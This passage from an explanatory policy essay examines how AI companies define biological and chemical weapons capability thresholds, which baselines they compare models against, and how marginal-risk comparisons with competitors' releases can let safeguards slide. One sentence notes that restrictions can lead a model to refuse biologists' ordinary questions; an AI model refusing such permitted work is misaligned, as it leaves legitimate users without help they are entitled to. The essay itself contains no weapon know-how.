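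Anthropic (2026) has recommended that federal law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Its own safety policy, like those of other companies, treats public information differently from SB 53.

### What the companies measure

Company policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern how much a model would help particular people:

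| Policy | Whose ability counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" threshold (April 2025) | Novices with a basic technical background, making known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, lower threshold (2026) | People with a basic technical background, making non-novel weapons | Basic internet resources, in its planning trials |
| Anthropic, higher threshold (2026) | Groups such as expert-backed teams, making novel weapons | Mainly expert judgement of what such teams lack |
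| Google DeepMind, first uplift level (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | No year given in the definition |
| Meta, "Critical" threshold (February 2025) | Anyone attempting one of its threat scenarios | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the scenario |

None of these definitions excludes public information as such. A model would cross OpenAI's threshold if novices using it could make something that similar novices with only older tools could not, even if every sentence the model wrote were already online.

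Companies have relied partly on indirect evidence to apply these definitions. OpenAI has relied heavily on tests of models working alone, such as questions about laboratory troubleshooting. When it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it applied its "High" safeguards as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have enough technical knowledge to reach that alert level. Anthropic has run trials with people as well as tests of models alone, but when it first applied its stronger safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

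It makes sense for companies to add safeguards before the evidence of uplift is conclusive, because a trial large enough to give a conclusive answer may take longer than the time between model releases. But this makes a company's decision to add safeguards weak evidence of uplift, since it may only mean that the company could no longer show its model was safe without them.

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, as crossed. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at that level. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

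The public-information argument is weaker at the higher threshold. Nobody has published a complete account of a weapon that does not yet exist, so an expert team would need judgement about untested ideas more than help finding and understanding papers. A trial that compares novices with and without a model provides little evidence of whether the model can help with such judgement, so Anthropic has to rely more on specialists' opinions, sometimes from very few people, according to the outside review of an earlier model, Mythos 5.1.

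### Other companies' models and fixed dates

A company that compares its new model with everything already available will usually find a small difference, because competitors have released similar models. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and that four companies, one after another, release models that raise the rate to 8%, 11%, 14% and 17%. Each model raises the rate by 3 percentage points over what was already available. If each company applies safeguards only when its model raises the rate by at least 5 points over existing tools, none of them will apply safeguards, even though the success rate has more than tripled. If they compared their models with the internet alone, every model from the second onwards would meet the threshold.

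Each company's claim would still be true. If the fourth company held its model back, people would use the third company's model and succeed 14% of the time. But every company can reason this way, and the next company can then cite each new release to excuse its own.

Meta's word "uniquely" suggests this kind of comparison. The preparedness report for Meta's open-weight Code World Model concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those in the current AI ecosystem. OpenAI's fixed baseline has an exception that could have a similar effect. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

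A careful comparison would also account for safeguards, because a competitor's model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is not a substitute for one that answers them, even if the two score similarly on a biology test. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed is a much closer substitute.

Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents the gradual slide, but it makes the comparison less realistic. In the example above, the fourth model raises people's success by 12 points over the internet alone, but withholding it would lower their success by only 3. A company that looked only at the first figure would overestimate how much harm it could prevent by acting alone, and might accept restrictions that seriously hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose ordinary questions the model refuses.

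Researchers also cannot give today's participants the internet of 2021. They can block chatbots, as Hong and colleagues did, but the remaining web includes several years of newer papers, videos and tutorials, some written with AI. If these have made the web more useful, a trial run now will show less uplift than a comparison with the 2021 internet would. On the other hand, people used to asking a chatbot may search less well without one, which would make the uplift look larger.

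A fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time. Once ordinary models comfortably exceed it, every new release crosses the threshold, and the company can't tell from the result whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. California's wording is a compromise, because its baseline can improve as the public web does but never includes other foundation models. Companies could avoid relying on any single baseline by publishing success rates for people with the internet alone, with the best model already available and with the new model. Outsiders could then see how much AI has raised the risk overall and how much the new model adds.
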